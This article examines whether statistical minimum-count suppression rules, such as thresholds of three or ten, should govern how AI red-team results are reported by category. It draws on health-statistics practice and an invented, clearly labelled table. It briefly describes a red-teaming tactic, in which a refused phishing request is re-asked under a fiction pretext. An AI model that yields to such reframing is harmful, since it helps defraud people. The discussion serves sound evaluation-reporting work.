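# Minimum-count suppression rules and the reporting of AI red-team results by category

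## How minimum-count rules work and what red-team tables contain

A minimum-count rule allows a table to show a figure only if it is based on at least a set number of units, usually people or events. Health departments, census offices and other producers of official statistics routinely apply such rules. For example, a health department that publishes stroke counts by county and age group might leave one entry blank because only four people in that county and age group had a stroke. In American health statistics the minimum is often ten or eleven.

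Companies that build AI systems, and outside groups that test them, publish similar tables. Testers try to get a system to produce harmful output, sort their attempts by type of harm, and report how often the attempts of each type succeeded. Some types have very few attempts, and others have many attempts but very few harmful outputs. Whether the statisticians' rule should apply to these tables too depends on what the rule is meant to prevent and what the tables count.

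### Cells, suppression and merging

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency behind the large public health insurance programmes in the United States, does not let researchers display any cell, or single table entry, with a value from 1 to 10. *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), published by ResDAC, which helps researchers use CMS data, gives the example of a table of 2,690 patients who had a certain procedure: 1,900 were aged 60 to 69, 400 were 70 to 74, 290 were 75 to 79, 94 were 80 to 84, and 6 were 85 or older. Researchers could not display this table as it stands because the count for the oldest group is below 11.

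One remedy is merging, which means combining a small category with another before publication. A single row for patients aged 80 and over would hold 100 people, well above the minimum. Another remedy is suppression, which means replacing the value with a symbol. Suppressing only the 6 doesn't hide it, because readers can subtract the other four rows from the total of 2,690 to recover it, a method statisticians call differencing. To prevent this, the researcher has to use complementary suppression, which means withholding a second cell, such as the 94, even though it is far above the minimum. Readers can still work out that the two oldest groups hold 100 patients between them, which is what the merged table shows.

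Percentages can also reveal a count. In another of ResDAC's examples, one table reports 200 white patients with diabetes and a second shows that 4 per cent of them have a stage III cancer. Anyone with both tables can calculate that this group contains 8 patients. For this reason, the Washington State Department of Health's *Department of Health Agency Standards for Reporting Data with Small Numbers* (2018) requires staff to suppress non-zero counts below ten and any rates derived from them. Staff must also merge categories where they can, so that they have less to suppress.

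Agencies set different minimums. CSTE (2026), the professional association of state epidemiologists in the United States, ran focus groups while preparing its reference document on data release. Some participants withheld cells of fewer than five people. One site did not report deaths in cells of fewer than three, and another did not report on denominators below 50,000. The last figure is much larger because it applies to the population from which the cases come, while the three and the five apply to the cases themselves.

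### Red-teaming, categories and incidents

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Red teams often look for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The usual input is a prompt, such as a typed request. A tester might ask a chatbot for a message that tricks people into revealing their bank details and, if it refuses, ask again while pretending to be writing a novel.

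Each such attempt is a trial, and a trial in which the system produces the harmful output is a failure. Developers usually report an "attack success rate" because these failures are successes for the attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, defines that rate as the fraction of individual attempts that drew a harmful response. This is the same as the failure rate, which is the failure count divided by the trial count.

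Deciding which outputs are harmful enough to count is difficult. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that researchers often adopt a criterion from an earlier dataset or an automated judge without stating it. It also compares eight ways of judging the same outputs and finds that the choice of judge and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one case, which of two models looked more robust. That choice can also affect whether a category meets a minimum count. For example, if a category had eight failures under a lenient judge and twelve under a strict one, a rule with a minimum of ten would suppress only the first figure.

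A category breakdown sorts trials by type of harm, by method of attack or by the group of people affected. For example, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) selected 264 starting prompts for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a standard test from the industry consortium MLCommons. They chose 24 for each of eleven categories of harm, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The benchmark separates these from categories of attack, such as role-play, which describe how the tester tries to get past the safeguards. A report can therefore tabulate the same trials by harm, by attack or by both. With eleven harms and the eleven attacks in the benchmark's reported results, a table by both would have 121 cells for each system, each with far fewer trials than the cells in either simple breakdown.

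MLCommons could make its categories equal in size because it chose the prompts in advance. Other tables are uneven. For example, *SIR* (2026) divides 50 red-team cases into seven categories, three of which contain only two to four cases each.

Incidents are a separate kind of data. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it an AI hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts as incidents both events that caused harm and events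 that could have. Two databases using these different definitions could therefore show different numbers for the same category in the same year.

An incident table also tends to lack a denominator. The OECD's own monitor gathers incidents from news outlets, which do not report uses of a system in which nothing went wrong. A minimum for such a table can apply only to the number of incidents. Red-team tables have two counts in every row, so "fewer than ten" could refer to either one.

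### An invented table of 500 trials

The figures below are invented. Suppose a developer runs 500 trials against a chatbot before releasing it. Each trial is one prompt and its answer, and reviewers judge every answer against the same written criterion.

| Category (invented data) | Failures | Trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 18 | 200 | 9.0% |
| Hate speech | 12 | 150 | 8.0% |
| Self-harm | 4 | 80 | 5.0% |
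| Cyberattack help | 3 | 42 | 7.1% |
| Privacy | 0 | 20 | 0.0% |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| **Total** | **38** | **500** | **7.6%** |

A developer could easily end up with categories this uneven in size, since almost anyone can write a prompt about fraud but few people are competent to judge an answer about biological weapons. The smallest category has the highest failure rate in the table because of a single failure, and the second smallest has the lowest rate.

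### Fewer than ten of what?

Suppose someone tells the developer to withhold any category with "fewer than ten". This could mean fewer than ten failures or fewer than ten trials, and the two readings produce different tables. Below, "c" marks a withheld value, as in the UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026).

| Category (invented data) | Minimum of ten failures | Minimum of ten trials |
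|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 18 of 200 | 18 of 200 |
| Hate speech | 12 of 150 | 12 of 150 |
| Self-harm | c of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Cyberattack help | c of 42 | 3 of 42 |
| Privacy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Biological weapons | c of 8 | c of c |
| **Total** | **38 of 500** | **38 of 500** |

A minimum on failures removes three categories: self-harm, cyberattack help and biological weapons. A minimum on trials removes biological weapons and nothing else. (It makes no difference here whether the rule bars values below ten, as in Washington State, or values up to and including ten, as at CMS, because no count in the table is exactly ten.)

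The privacy count stays in the failures column only because of a convention that zeros can be reported. CMS and Washington State both allow them, and Duke University's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements*, which lists the limits attached to various American health datasets, notes that every dataset on the list does too. Without this convention, zero would be suppressed as a count below ten, leaving a table with two categories. The result is a little odd for red-teaming, because the developer may report that the chatbot never failed on privacy and failed twelve times on hate speech, but not that it failed three times on cyberattacks.

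Official statistics use minimums for both numerators and denominators, so precedent does not settle which one the developer should use. Washington State's rule applies to the numerator, the number of cases in the cell. The Oregon Public Health Division's *Guidelines for Reporting Small Numbers to Protect Confidentiality* (2015) make the denominator the primary threshold for its programmes. Sometimes the two counts together cause the problem. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of a survey table in which 20 per cent of unemployed men aged 65 and over had recently seen a doctor, with a note that the percentage is based on five men, which means that only one had done so. The recommended fix is to withhold the percentage and round the five to ten.

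Failure counts fall as a chatbot gets safer, so a minimum on failures can withhold more of a red-team table when the chatbot improves. Trial counts depend on how the developer designs the test, not on how the chatbot behaves. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot, reruns the same 500 prompts, and now finds 9 failures on fraud and 6 on hate speech, with the other rows unchanged. A minimum of ten failures would then withhold every category except privacy, while a minimum on trials would withhold the same single row as before.

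The two readings give very different results on the MLCommons benchmark. Every category has 24 starting prompts, so a minimum of ten trials withholds nothing. Before any attack, the systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers about 11 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, 24 prompts, each run once, would produce between two and three failures, so a minimum of ten failures would withhold most of the figures in a typical system's column.

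Neither column of the second table is ready to publish, because both still show the totals. In the trials column, a reader can recover the whole biological weapons row by subtraction, since 500 minus 492 is 8 trials and 38 minus 37 is 1 failure. The developer would have to withhold a second row too. If that row were privacy, a reader could learn only that the two categories together had 1 failure in 28 trials. Withholding three counts in the failures column gives each some protection. A reader can work out that they add up to 8 and, because the rule shows zeros, that none of them is zero. That leaves 21 possible combinations, with each count between 1 and 6. For biological weapons, the reader may have mostly wanted to know whether there was at least one failure, and the table still reveals that.

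### The argument for carrying the rule over

Why would anyone apply these rules to a chatbot's test results? The reasoning by analogy is natural enough, and it goes as follows.

1. Statistical agencies withhold small cells in order to prevent certain harms.
2. Tables of red-team results by category have small cells.
3. Publishing those cells risks the same harms.
4. Therefore developers and testers should withhold them.

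This is the transfer argument. Its first premise is documented in the Oregon Health Authority's *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2025), which give two reasons for suppression: confidentiality, because the agency must protect the people the data represent, and reliability, because its data must be trustworthy. The second premise is true of at least some published tables, as the three tiny categories in *SIR* show, but how often it is true depends on whether "small" refers to trials or to failures. Even if the premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because a risk of harm is a reason to take some precaution, and withholding is only one option. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, however.

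The phrase "the same harms" in that premise implies that the harms occur together, and in a table about people they often do. A single sentence in the Government Analysis Function's standard notice for publishers states that cells with few respondents are more likely to breach confidentiality and are also likely to be unreliable. A publisher who withholds a small cell with both defects has little need to say which one was decisive.

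The two harms have different causes, though. Disclosure means learning who someone in the data is or a confidential fact about them, so it can happen only when the items counted relate to a person or organisation. The 6 in the CMS table counts patients, while the 4 in the self-harm row of the invented table counts chatbot answers, which may or may not involve an identifiable person, depending on where the prompts came from and who typed them. An unstable figure can mislead readers even when no person is involved, because one failure in eight trials is a shaky basis for a rate whether the eight units are patients or prompts.

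The Washington State Department of Health treats confidentiality and reliability separately. Its minimum of ten for confidentiality is mandatory, but analysts decide when and how to apply its advice on reliability. Analysts whose data contain nothing confidential or potentially identifying may read only the statistical part of the guidance. A red-team table could contain such information throughout, not at all, or only in part, if some prompts came from real users' conversations and the rest from a script. The third premise therefore needs a separate test for each harm, based on the units in the particular table, and it may hold for one harm and fail for the other.

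## Protecting confidentiality: where the minimums of three and ten come from

Readers can learn something about a particular person from a table that names nobody, and minimum-count rules exist largely to prevent this. There is a short logical argument for the usual minimum of three. The other usual minimum, ten, has no comparable argument behind it and rests on some practical experience and a good deal of imitation.

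### What readers can learn about people from a table

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical offices, gives the example of a table covering 70 people in one area, only one of whom is a single woman. Anyone who lives nearby can probably say who she is. This is identity disclosure, where a reader connects an entry in the table with a particular person. By itself it does little damage, since the neighbours already knew that she was a single woman. But if the office also publishes a table of the same 70 people by hours worked, and it shows that the single woman works 15 hours or less, the neighbours learn something new about her. This is attribute disclosure.

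Group disclosure can reveal something about a person even if no one can find that person in the table. In another of the handbook's examples, all six married people in an area work full time, so a reader who knows that a neighbour is married also knows that the neighbour works full time. The same would be true if there were six hundred married people. A minimum count therefore doesn't prevent group disclosure, and the usual exemption of zeros from suppression can cause it. The Washington State Department of Health warns that if a school's survey results show zero students who had not used drugs, readers learn that every student had used them.

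Cox, in *Disclosure Risk and Data Quality* (2011), explains why minimum counts miss such cases. Some intruders are on a "fishing expedition" to identify anybody, perhaps to embarrass the agency, and would naturally start with the smallest counts. Others already have someone in mind. If 90 of the 100 people in a group share a trait, these intruders can be 90 per cent sure that a group member they know has it. A minimum count of five won't prevent this inference if every other cell is zero or at least five. Cox thinks the rule suited a time when clerks prepared tables by hand and few people could attempt a targeted search because they lacked computers.

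### The argument for three

The case for a minimum of three is easiest to see in business statistics, where a cell often holds a sum of money. Suppose a table gives the total turnover of the mining companies in a region.

1. If the region has one mining company, the total is that company's turnover. Any competitor who knows there is only one can read it off.
2. If there are two, an outsider can't split the total. But each company knows its own turnover and can subtract it, which leaves the other's.
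3. If there are three, the same subtraction leaves the combined turnover of two companies, and the one doing the subtracting can't tell how much belongs to which.

Three is the smallest number of contributors at which nobody can work out any one contributor's exact figure, provided the contributors don't pool what they know. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, calls three the only minimum with an objective logical basis.

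Hundepool and colleagues conclude in their handbook that a minimum above three "normally does not make much sense", even allowing for the proviso about pooling. In their example, three of four mining companies share a financial adviser, who could subtract their turnovers from the total and find the fourth. A minimum of five would prevent that, but an agency usually can't know how many of the contributions an intruder already has. If 99 of the 100 companies in a cell are on the stock market and publish their turnover, anyone can work out the hundredth, and a rule against this would have to withhold every cell with fewer than 101 companies.

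The argument is a little weaker for plain counts, because there is no total from which someone could subtract their own value. If a table shows that two people in a village have a certain illness, each of them learns that there is exactly one other and may be able to guess who it is. They can then learn more about that person from any other table that uses the same categories. Ritchie points out that a count of one identifies someone only if the reader knows that the person is unique in the population, or knows that the person is in the data and unique there. Agencies avoid ones and twos anyway, partly because such small counts have little statistical value and partly to show the public that they are being careful.

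Several American agencies used a minimum of three in the mid-2000s, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*. The agriculture department's statistics service withheld totals that came from fewer than three farms. Where the Census Bureau applied a minimum to cells, it most often required three people from three different households. The Bureau of Economic Analysis withheld dollar totals but published the number of foreign affiliates in a country or industry, however small, because it did not consider that number sensitive.

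A total with three or more contributors can still reveal one contributor's figure. In another of the handbook's examples, a region has 51 mining companies and one of them earns 99 per cent of the turnover, so the published total is a very good estimate of that company's figure. Many agencies therefore also withhold a total when the contributions of everyone outside the top two add up to less than a set percentage of the largest. At the Bureau of Economic Analysis, this rule also enforced a minimum of three companies, because a cell with only one or two has nobody outside the top two and always fails.

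This reasoning assumes that contributors know their own figures. In the invented table of red-team results, the three failures under cyberattack help are answers from one chatbot, so there are no separate contributors who could subtract their own figures from the total to learn the others'. But if an industry body added together the failures of two rival developers, each could subtract its own and learn the other's, as the mining companies could.

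### Recovering a withheld figure

Withholding a small cell is often not enough, because readers can work it out by subtracting the published cells from the total, which is called differencing. In the invented table, the developer had to withhold a second row, such as privacy, to keep readers from recovering the biological weapons row this way. If the developer then announces in a press release that its chatbot gave no harmful answers to 20 privacy prompts, readers can subtract that row too and recover the 1 failure in 8 trials.

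Ritchie thanks a colleague at the UK tax authority for pointing out that the paper referred to "disclosure risk" when it meant "information recovery". The distinction matters for red-team tables, where readers could often recover a number about a chatbot without learning anything about any person.

In a table with totals for both rows and columns, hiding one cell usually means hiding three more. In Washington State's example, a health table by age and race, the publisher protects the count for Black people under 35 by also withholding another age group in the same column, another racial group in the same row, and the cell where those two meet. These three additional counts may all be far above the minimum. The state calls the method a last resort.

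ResDAC suggests a less restrictive option for simple tables. In its example of 2,690 patients, 6 were aged 85 or older and 1,900 were in their sixties. The researcher can report the oldest group as "<11" and the youngest as ">1895", and leave the other rows unchanged. The bound on the youngest group adds no information, because readers can already work out that the two groups add up to 1,906, so if one is below 11 the other must be above 1,895.

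Subtraction is harder to prevent when the figures come from separate tables, perhaps from separate publishers. Washington State gives an example using real births from 2005, with the place names changed. ZIP code 47863 straddled two counties. Of the 82 births to its residents, 81 were to mothers in County B and one was to a mother in County A. Suppose one agency publishes mothers' previous pregnancies by ZIP code and another publishes them by county. The ZIP codes wholly or partly in County B add up to 1,422 births, while the county total is 1,421. The difference is the one mother in County A, and a neighbour who knows her can subtract the pregnancy figures in the same way to find out how many times she had been pregnant before.

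The next table shows how much withholding small ZIP codes would help. The last row follows from the department's figures but does not appear in its account.

| Births in the part of ZIP code 47863 in County A | Nothing withheld | 1–4 withheld | 1–9 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld ZIP codes in County B | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Visible births in ZIP codes touching County B | 1,422 | 1,416 | 1,399 |
| Possible total, including withheld ZIP codes | 1,422 | 1,419–1,428 | 1,404–1,444 |
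| Possible births after subtracting County B's 1,421 | 1 | 0–7 | 0–23 |
| Possible births if the reader also uses County A's total | 1 | 0–6 | 0–12 |

Each withheld ZIP code had at least one birth and at most the largest count the rule withholds. Under the 1–4 rule, three withheld codes therefore add between 3 and 12 births to the visible 1,416. Subtracting County B's total leaves at most 7 births to mothers across the border. Under the 1–9 rule, the same steps leave at most 23, which looks much safer.

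A reader who also looked at County A could narrow this down. County A had 450 births. Under the 1–9 rule, the visible ZIP codes wholly inside it add up to 432 births, and another six ZIP codes are hidden. Each of those six had at least one birth, so at most 12 of the remaining 18 births are left for the shared ZIP code. The department's own sums suggest that the higher minimum triples the reader's uncertainty, but with County A's figures it roughly doubles it.

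The department also points out that the protection depends partly on chance. If the three small ZIP codes hidden under the 1–4 rule had each had 4 births, County B's total would have been 1,427, and a reader could have narrowed the answer to zero or one. A neighbour who knew of one such mother would then know she was the only one. The same thing could happen under the 1–9 rule only if all five hidden codes had 9 births each, which is much less likely.

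No agency can rule such accidents out. Ritchie notes that for any table, some other table differs from it by a single person. To prove that nobody could ever construct that second table, an agency would have to know every table that anyone has made or will make from the same data. Publishers of official statistics can at least plan their tables together, which isn't possible for researchers who each ask their own questions of a shared dataset. In Britain, the minimum of ten took hold in a research facility.

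### How ten was chosen in Britain

In 2003 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, ran a secure facility for researchers called the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. Until then researchers had followed the same minimum as official statistics, three. Ritchie reports that the laboratory's team thought this was too low and didn't show that they took checking results seriously.

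The team had some evidence for going higher. Simulations with random data, since lost, suggested that opportunities for differencing fell very quickly once the minimum rose above five or six. Another analysis suggested that a higher minimum would also deal with cells in which several respondents belonged to the same business. This evidence might have justified a minimum of six or seven. The choice of ten owed more to convenience. One of the researchers already used it as a personal rule, and a straw poll suggested that other users could accept it.

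A minimum of ten was unusual at the time, even within ONS. About fifteen years later, Ritchie judged it the most popular minimum for research results worldwide, although secure facilities in the UK public sector still used anything from three to thirty. One facility used five by default and ten for more sensitive data. Ritchie has watched trainers defend ten to researchers as though the number had inherent power, and says they always lose the argument. Ritchie attributes its popularity to ten being a memorable round number and to other people using it.

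### Ritchie's simulations

To replace the lost evidence, Ritchie tested sixteen minimums, from 3 to 30, on simulated and then real data. The study covers three ways readers can recover small counts.

In the simplest case, a reader subtracts a table about part of a population from a table about all of it. One of Ritchie's illustrations has 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54, of whom 11 are homeowners, so subtraction reveals that one is not. Neither a minimum of three nor a minimum of ten prevents this, because 12 and 11 pass both. The minimum would have to be 35 to stop readers from deriving any count of one or two in that illustration.

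A reader can also compare row totals between tables. Researchers often leave withheld cells out of a row's total so that nobody can recover them from within the table. But if another table gives the full total for the same row, the difference between the two totals is the withheld figure. Finally, a reader can use percentages. If a table shows 20 urban residents in an age group and lists 90 per cent of them as white, the reader can work out that two are not white.

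For each combination of settings, Ritchie's program generated 1,000 random datasets. It varied how lopsided the categories were, with homeowners, for instance, making up 70 to 95 per cent of the population. It then applied each minimum and counted the cells that a reader could recover. Ritchie's first score counts only recovered ones and twos, on the view that these are what a publisher needs to hide. The second counts any recovered cell below the minimum, so under a minimum of 30 a recovered 29 is a failure. These are the results for subtracting part of a population from the whole, with ten age groups of roughly equal size.

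| Share of simulated runs with… | Minimum of 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 observations** | | | | |
| no ones or twos exposed | 5% | 33% | 45% | 52% |
| no cells below the minimum exposed | 5% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| no cells withheld | 49% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| **5,000 observations** | | | | |
| no ones or twos exposed | 65% | 65% | 66% | 78% |
| no cells below the minimum exposed | 65% | 31% | 21% | 20% |
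| no cells withheld | 100% | 98% | 86% | 67% |

With 500 observations, a minimum of ten protected counts of one and two much better than a minimum of three, though it still failed in two thirds of the runs. But about half the runs produced tables that the publisher could release in full under a minimum of three, and almost none did under a minimum of ten. With 5,000 observations, raising the minimum from three to ten made no visible difference to the protection of ones and twos, which improved much only at a minimum of 30.

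When any recovered cell below the minimum counts as a failure, higher minimums mostly did worse. In 12 per cent of the runs with 5,000 observations and a minimum of 30, every cell that a reader could derive by subtraction was below 30. Ritchie takes this to mean that a higher minimum can increase risk, but it increases only the number of cells that the publisher undertakes to hide and then fails to. A reader can't learn more from a table published under a minimum of ten than from the same table published under a minimum of three, because anyone who has the table with the lower minimum could blank out every cell below ten and get the other.

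One of Ritchie's real datasets, 686 yearly records from charities' published accounts, shows how this happens. With any minimum up to six, every cell in the tables used to compare row totals was large enough to publish, so there was nothing to recover. With a minimum of ten, the publisher would have withheld a fifth of the cells, but readers could still have worked out the hidden figure from the row totals in 80 per cent of the rows.

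Raising the minimum helped least with percentages. With 5,000 observations, the share of runs with no exposed ones or twos was 28 per cent whether the minimum was three, ten or fifteen, and only 36 per cent when it was 30. Ritchie suggests that clearer guidance for the people who check tables might help more here than a higher minimum.

The real datasets exposed fewer small counts than the simulated ones. Besides the charities, Ritchie used a survey of about 19,000 employees and a subset of nearly 5,000 low-paid ones. Whatever the minimum, none of these datasets exposed a count of one or two through subtracted tables or row totals. Percentages exposed none in the largest dataset, but they exposed 13 per cent of the implied cells among the low-paid and 60 per cent among the charities. Ritchie found no natural break, such as five, ten or twenty, after which the risk dropped consistently, and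 ten was neither better nor worse than other minimums for managing risk.

### The move to ten in American health statistics

The American health agencies arrived at ten by a different route. The Medicare rule against publishing counts from 1 to 10 already includes something like the guidance that Ritchie recommends. It covers any figure from which a reader could derive such a count, whether through percentages, subtraction or some other formula. It also applies to counts of people excluded from a study. In one of ResDAC's examples, a researcher starts with 2,000 breast cancer patients, keeps the 1,993 who received a certain drug, and so may not report that 7 were excluded. The researcher can instead merge two steps of the selection and report only the combined number of exclusions. *Factors Associated With Rectal Spacer Use in Prostate Cancer Patients*, a study of Medicare records, follows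 the rule in this wider form, omitting every count below 11 and any percentage that would let readers work one out.

In 2011, the National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles American birth and death records, expanded the range of counts it withheld from 1–4 to 1–9. Washington State reports that the center made the change because it had found that the old rule failed to prevent the disclosure of an individual's information. CDC's *Data Use Restrictions* now forbids users of WONDER, the public database that carries these records, from publishing any statistic representing nine or fewer births or deaths.

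From there the number spread. Washington State says that it based its own minimum primarily on the center's practice, and the Arkansas Department of Health's *ADH Small Numbers Standards* (2025) repeat the rule in nearly the same words. This looks rather like what happened in Britain, except that the agency being copied had a failure to point to. (Some health agencies also have minimums in this region because rates based on few events are unstable, which is a separate reason.)

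The 2011 change is some evidence against Ritchie's finding. In one respect it is better evidence than a simulation, because the center was responding to a problem that had occurred in real data. It shows that hiding counts up to 4 was not enough for American birth and death records, which cover nearly everyone and which users can break down in many ways. It doesn't show that hiding counts up to 9 is enough, or that hiding counts up to 6 would not have been. Washington State says that neither rule is guaranteed to prevent disclosure, only that the higher one makes it substantially less likely.

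Ritchie's results are compatible with that, since higher minimums did expose fewer ones and twos. The births example also helps explain why there is no natural break, so an agency has to decide where to stop. Suppose a reader knows that *k* cells are hidden and the minimum is *m*. Each hidden cell could hold anything from 1 to *m* − 1, so the lowest and highest possible sums are *k*(*m* − 2) apart. For the three County B cells hidden under the 1–4 rule, the gap is 3 × 3 = 9, and for the five hidden under the 1–9 rule, it is 5 × 8 = 40. Raising the minimum by one, whether from nine to ten or from ten to eleven, widens the gap by *k*, plus a little more if the change hides extra cells, so protection improves steadily.

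Raising the minimum can cause a severe loss of information. *Accurate spatiotemporal mapping of drug overdose deaths by machine learning* reports that the fewer-than-ten rule hid the exact number of overdose deaths in about 69 per cent of American counties for 2017. The researchers estimated the missing counts by dividing the known total of hidden deaths among those counties in proportion to their populations. *Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER* reports that the rule makes it much harder to estimate death rates for rural areas and minority populations, where chronic disease is often most common.

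An agency that chooses a minimum of ten over three therefore withholds more results in exchange for a margin of safety against differencing. That can be justified when the hidden cells describe patients or mothers. For a red-team table, it depends on whether someone who recovered "1 of 8" would learn anything about a person or a company. If not, the margin protects nobody, and the developer would be withholding results to meet a minimum that a British laboratory used because it was convenient and an American agency considered safer than five.

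### Noise and thresholds in the 2020 census

For parts of the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau switched from relying on minimum counts to adding random noise to protect confidentiality. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used for the Bureau's tables of detailed racial and ethnic groups, which give figures such as the number of people of Albanian origin in a county.

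For most groups, the program first adds a random positive or negative number to the true count. It compares the noisy result with a series of thresholds to decide whether the group gets only a total or a breakdown by sex and 4, 9 or 23 age bands. Then it adds fresh noise to the true figures at that level of detail to produce the figures for publication. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published figures can depend on any one person's record. The limit still holds if a reader subtracts one table from another, because the result still contains noise.

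Noise can make a county with no Albanian residents appear to have eight. To avoid this, the bureau withholds noisy totals below a cut-off for areas smaller than a state, unless the totals are broken down by age and sex. More noise requires a higher cut-off. For detailed groups in a county, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.6 people, and a cut-off of 21 withholds 99.99 per cent of true zeros. For broader groups, such as everyone of European origin, the noise is larger and the equivalent cut-off is 93.

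As a result, the tables omit some real communities, occasionally including ones with more members than the cut-off. The published totals also tend to be too high, because a small group appears only if the noise pushed its count up. The cut-off isn't needed for confidentiality, which the noise already protects. The bureau could publish every noisy count, including ones and twos, without weakening the guarantee.

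## Protecting readers from unstable figures

The other purpose of minimum-count rules is reliability, which applies to red-team tables more readily than confidentiality does. But American health agencies have set different minimums for reliability, and statisticians disagree about whether to hide an unstable figure or print it with a warning.

### Why small counts are unstable

In the invented table, the chatbot failed on 4 of 80 self-harm prompts. Suppose its true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent and the developer tests it again with 80 new prompts. About 23 per cent of such reruns would give a rate of 2.5 per cent or less, and about 21 per cent would give a rate of 7.5 per cent or more. The measured rate would therefore be off by at least half in about 44 per cent of reruns, although the chatbot hadn't changed. The fraud rate, based on 18 failures in 200 trials, is much steadier. If the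 true rate is 9 per cent, only about 3.5 per cent of reruns would be off by at least half.

The usual measure of this instability is the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a figure, expressed as a percentage of the figure. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, derive it for American death rates. They treat the number of deaths in a year as one of many results that the same circumstances could have produced, and they assume that it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for infrequent events. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count of *x* has a standard error of about √*x*. Its relative standard error is therefore

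√*x* ÷ *x* = 1/√*x*

The relative standard error is 31.6 per cent for 10 events, 25 per cent for 16 and 22.4 per cent for 20. Halving it requires four times as many events. Population size doesn't affect it, because dividing the count and its standard error by the same population leaves their ratio unchanged. Ten deaths in a small town and ten in a large country therefore give equally unstable rates, which is why reliability minimums for death rates apply to the number of deaths.

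A red-team category has a fixed number of trials, so √((1 − *p*)/*x*) is a more accurate formula for the relative standard error than 1/√*x*, where *p* is the failure rate and *x* is the number of failures. The two formulas nearly agree when failures are rare. For self-harm, 1/√*x* gives 50 per cent and the more accurate formula gives 49 per cent.

### The exact confidence interval

Unlike a relative standard error, a confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with a result. For percentages, American health statisticians prefer the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. For 4 failures in 80 trials, this interval runs from 1.4 to 12.3 per cent.

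The upper limit, 12.3 per cent, is the true rate above which the developer would see four or fewer failures less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The lower limit, 1.4 per cent, is the true rate below which four or more failures would turn up less than 2.5 per cent of the time. Allowing 2.5 per cent at each end makes this a 95 per cent interval.

Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) chose this interval in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* partly because it performs well when there are few events. It is also cautious, generally covering the true rate in more than 95 per cent of repeated samples. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, often covers the true rate in fewer than 95 per cent of samples and can produce impossible limits. For the chatbot's 3 failures in 42 trials on cyberattack help, the familiar method gives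 minus 0.6 to 14.9 per cent, while the exact interval runs from 1.5 to 19.5 per cent.

### Minimums of 20, 16 and 10 events

Starting with its 1989 data, the National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths. Kochanek and colleagues call this limit "a convenient, if somewhat arbitrary, benchmark".

The federal cancer statistics use a minimum count of 16 cases. CDC's *Suppression of Rates and Counts* explains that with fewer than 16 cases the standard error is about a quarter of the rate or more. (The page describes the error as 25 per cent "larger than the rate itself", but the formula gives 25 per cent *of* the rate.) Its other justification is that below 16 the 95 per cent confidence interval is at least as wide as the rate. That is correct for the usual approximate method, but the exact interval becomes narrower than the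 rate only when the count reaches 18. CDC considers 16 more than sufficient to protect patients' confidentiality, so reliability determines the minimum in these tables.

The center has since lowered its minimum to 10. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023) requires at least 10 events in the numerator and at least 10 in the denominator. It also requires the 95 per cent interval to be no wider than 160 per cent of the estimate. For deaths, it uses an exact interval based on the Poisson distribution. This table shows how the width test works for plain counts.

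| Events | Relative standard error | Exact 95% interval for the count | Width as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37.8% | 2.8 to 14.4 | 166% |
| 8 | 35.4% | 3.5 to 15.8 | 154% |
| 10 | 31.6% | 4.8 to 18.4 | 136% |
| 16 | 25.0% | 9.1 to 26.0 | 105% |
| 20 | 22.4% | 12.2 to 30.9 | 93% |

A count of 7 fails the 160 per cent width test and a count of 8 passes it, so the separate minimum of ten makes the test redundant for plain counts of deaths. The test matters for more complicated figures. An age-adjusted death rate is a weighted average of the rates in each age group, so a few deaths in a heavily weighted group can make it unstable even when the total exceeds ten. In simulations based on a survey of doctors' visits, the 160 per cent limit corresponded to a numerator as high as 30.

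According to the 2023 standard, a count of ten corresponds to a relative standard error close to the 30 per cent limit that the center had often used before. Kochanek and colleagues add that ten is consistent with the minimum that the center already required for confidentiality. This agreement is convenient, but it does not follow from the arithmetic of Poisson counts. The table shows no sudden drop in relative standard error at 10, 16 or 20, so each minimum depends on how much error the publisher will tolerate.

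### Applying the standard for proportions to the invented table

A failure rate in a red-team table is a proportion, so the center's 2017 standard fits it better than the one for death rates. The standard has no minimum number of events. It works in stages:

1. Withhold the proportion if the denominator is below 30.
2. Otherwise calculate the exact 95 per cent interval. Withhold the proportion if the interval is 30 percentage points wide or more.
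3. Publish it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide.
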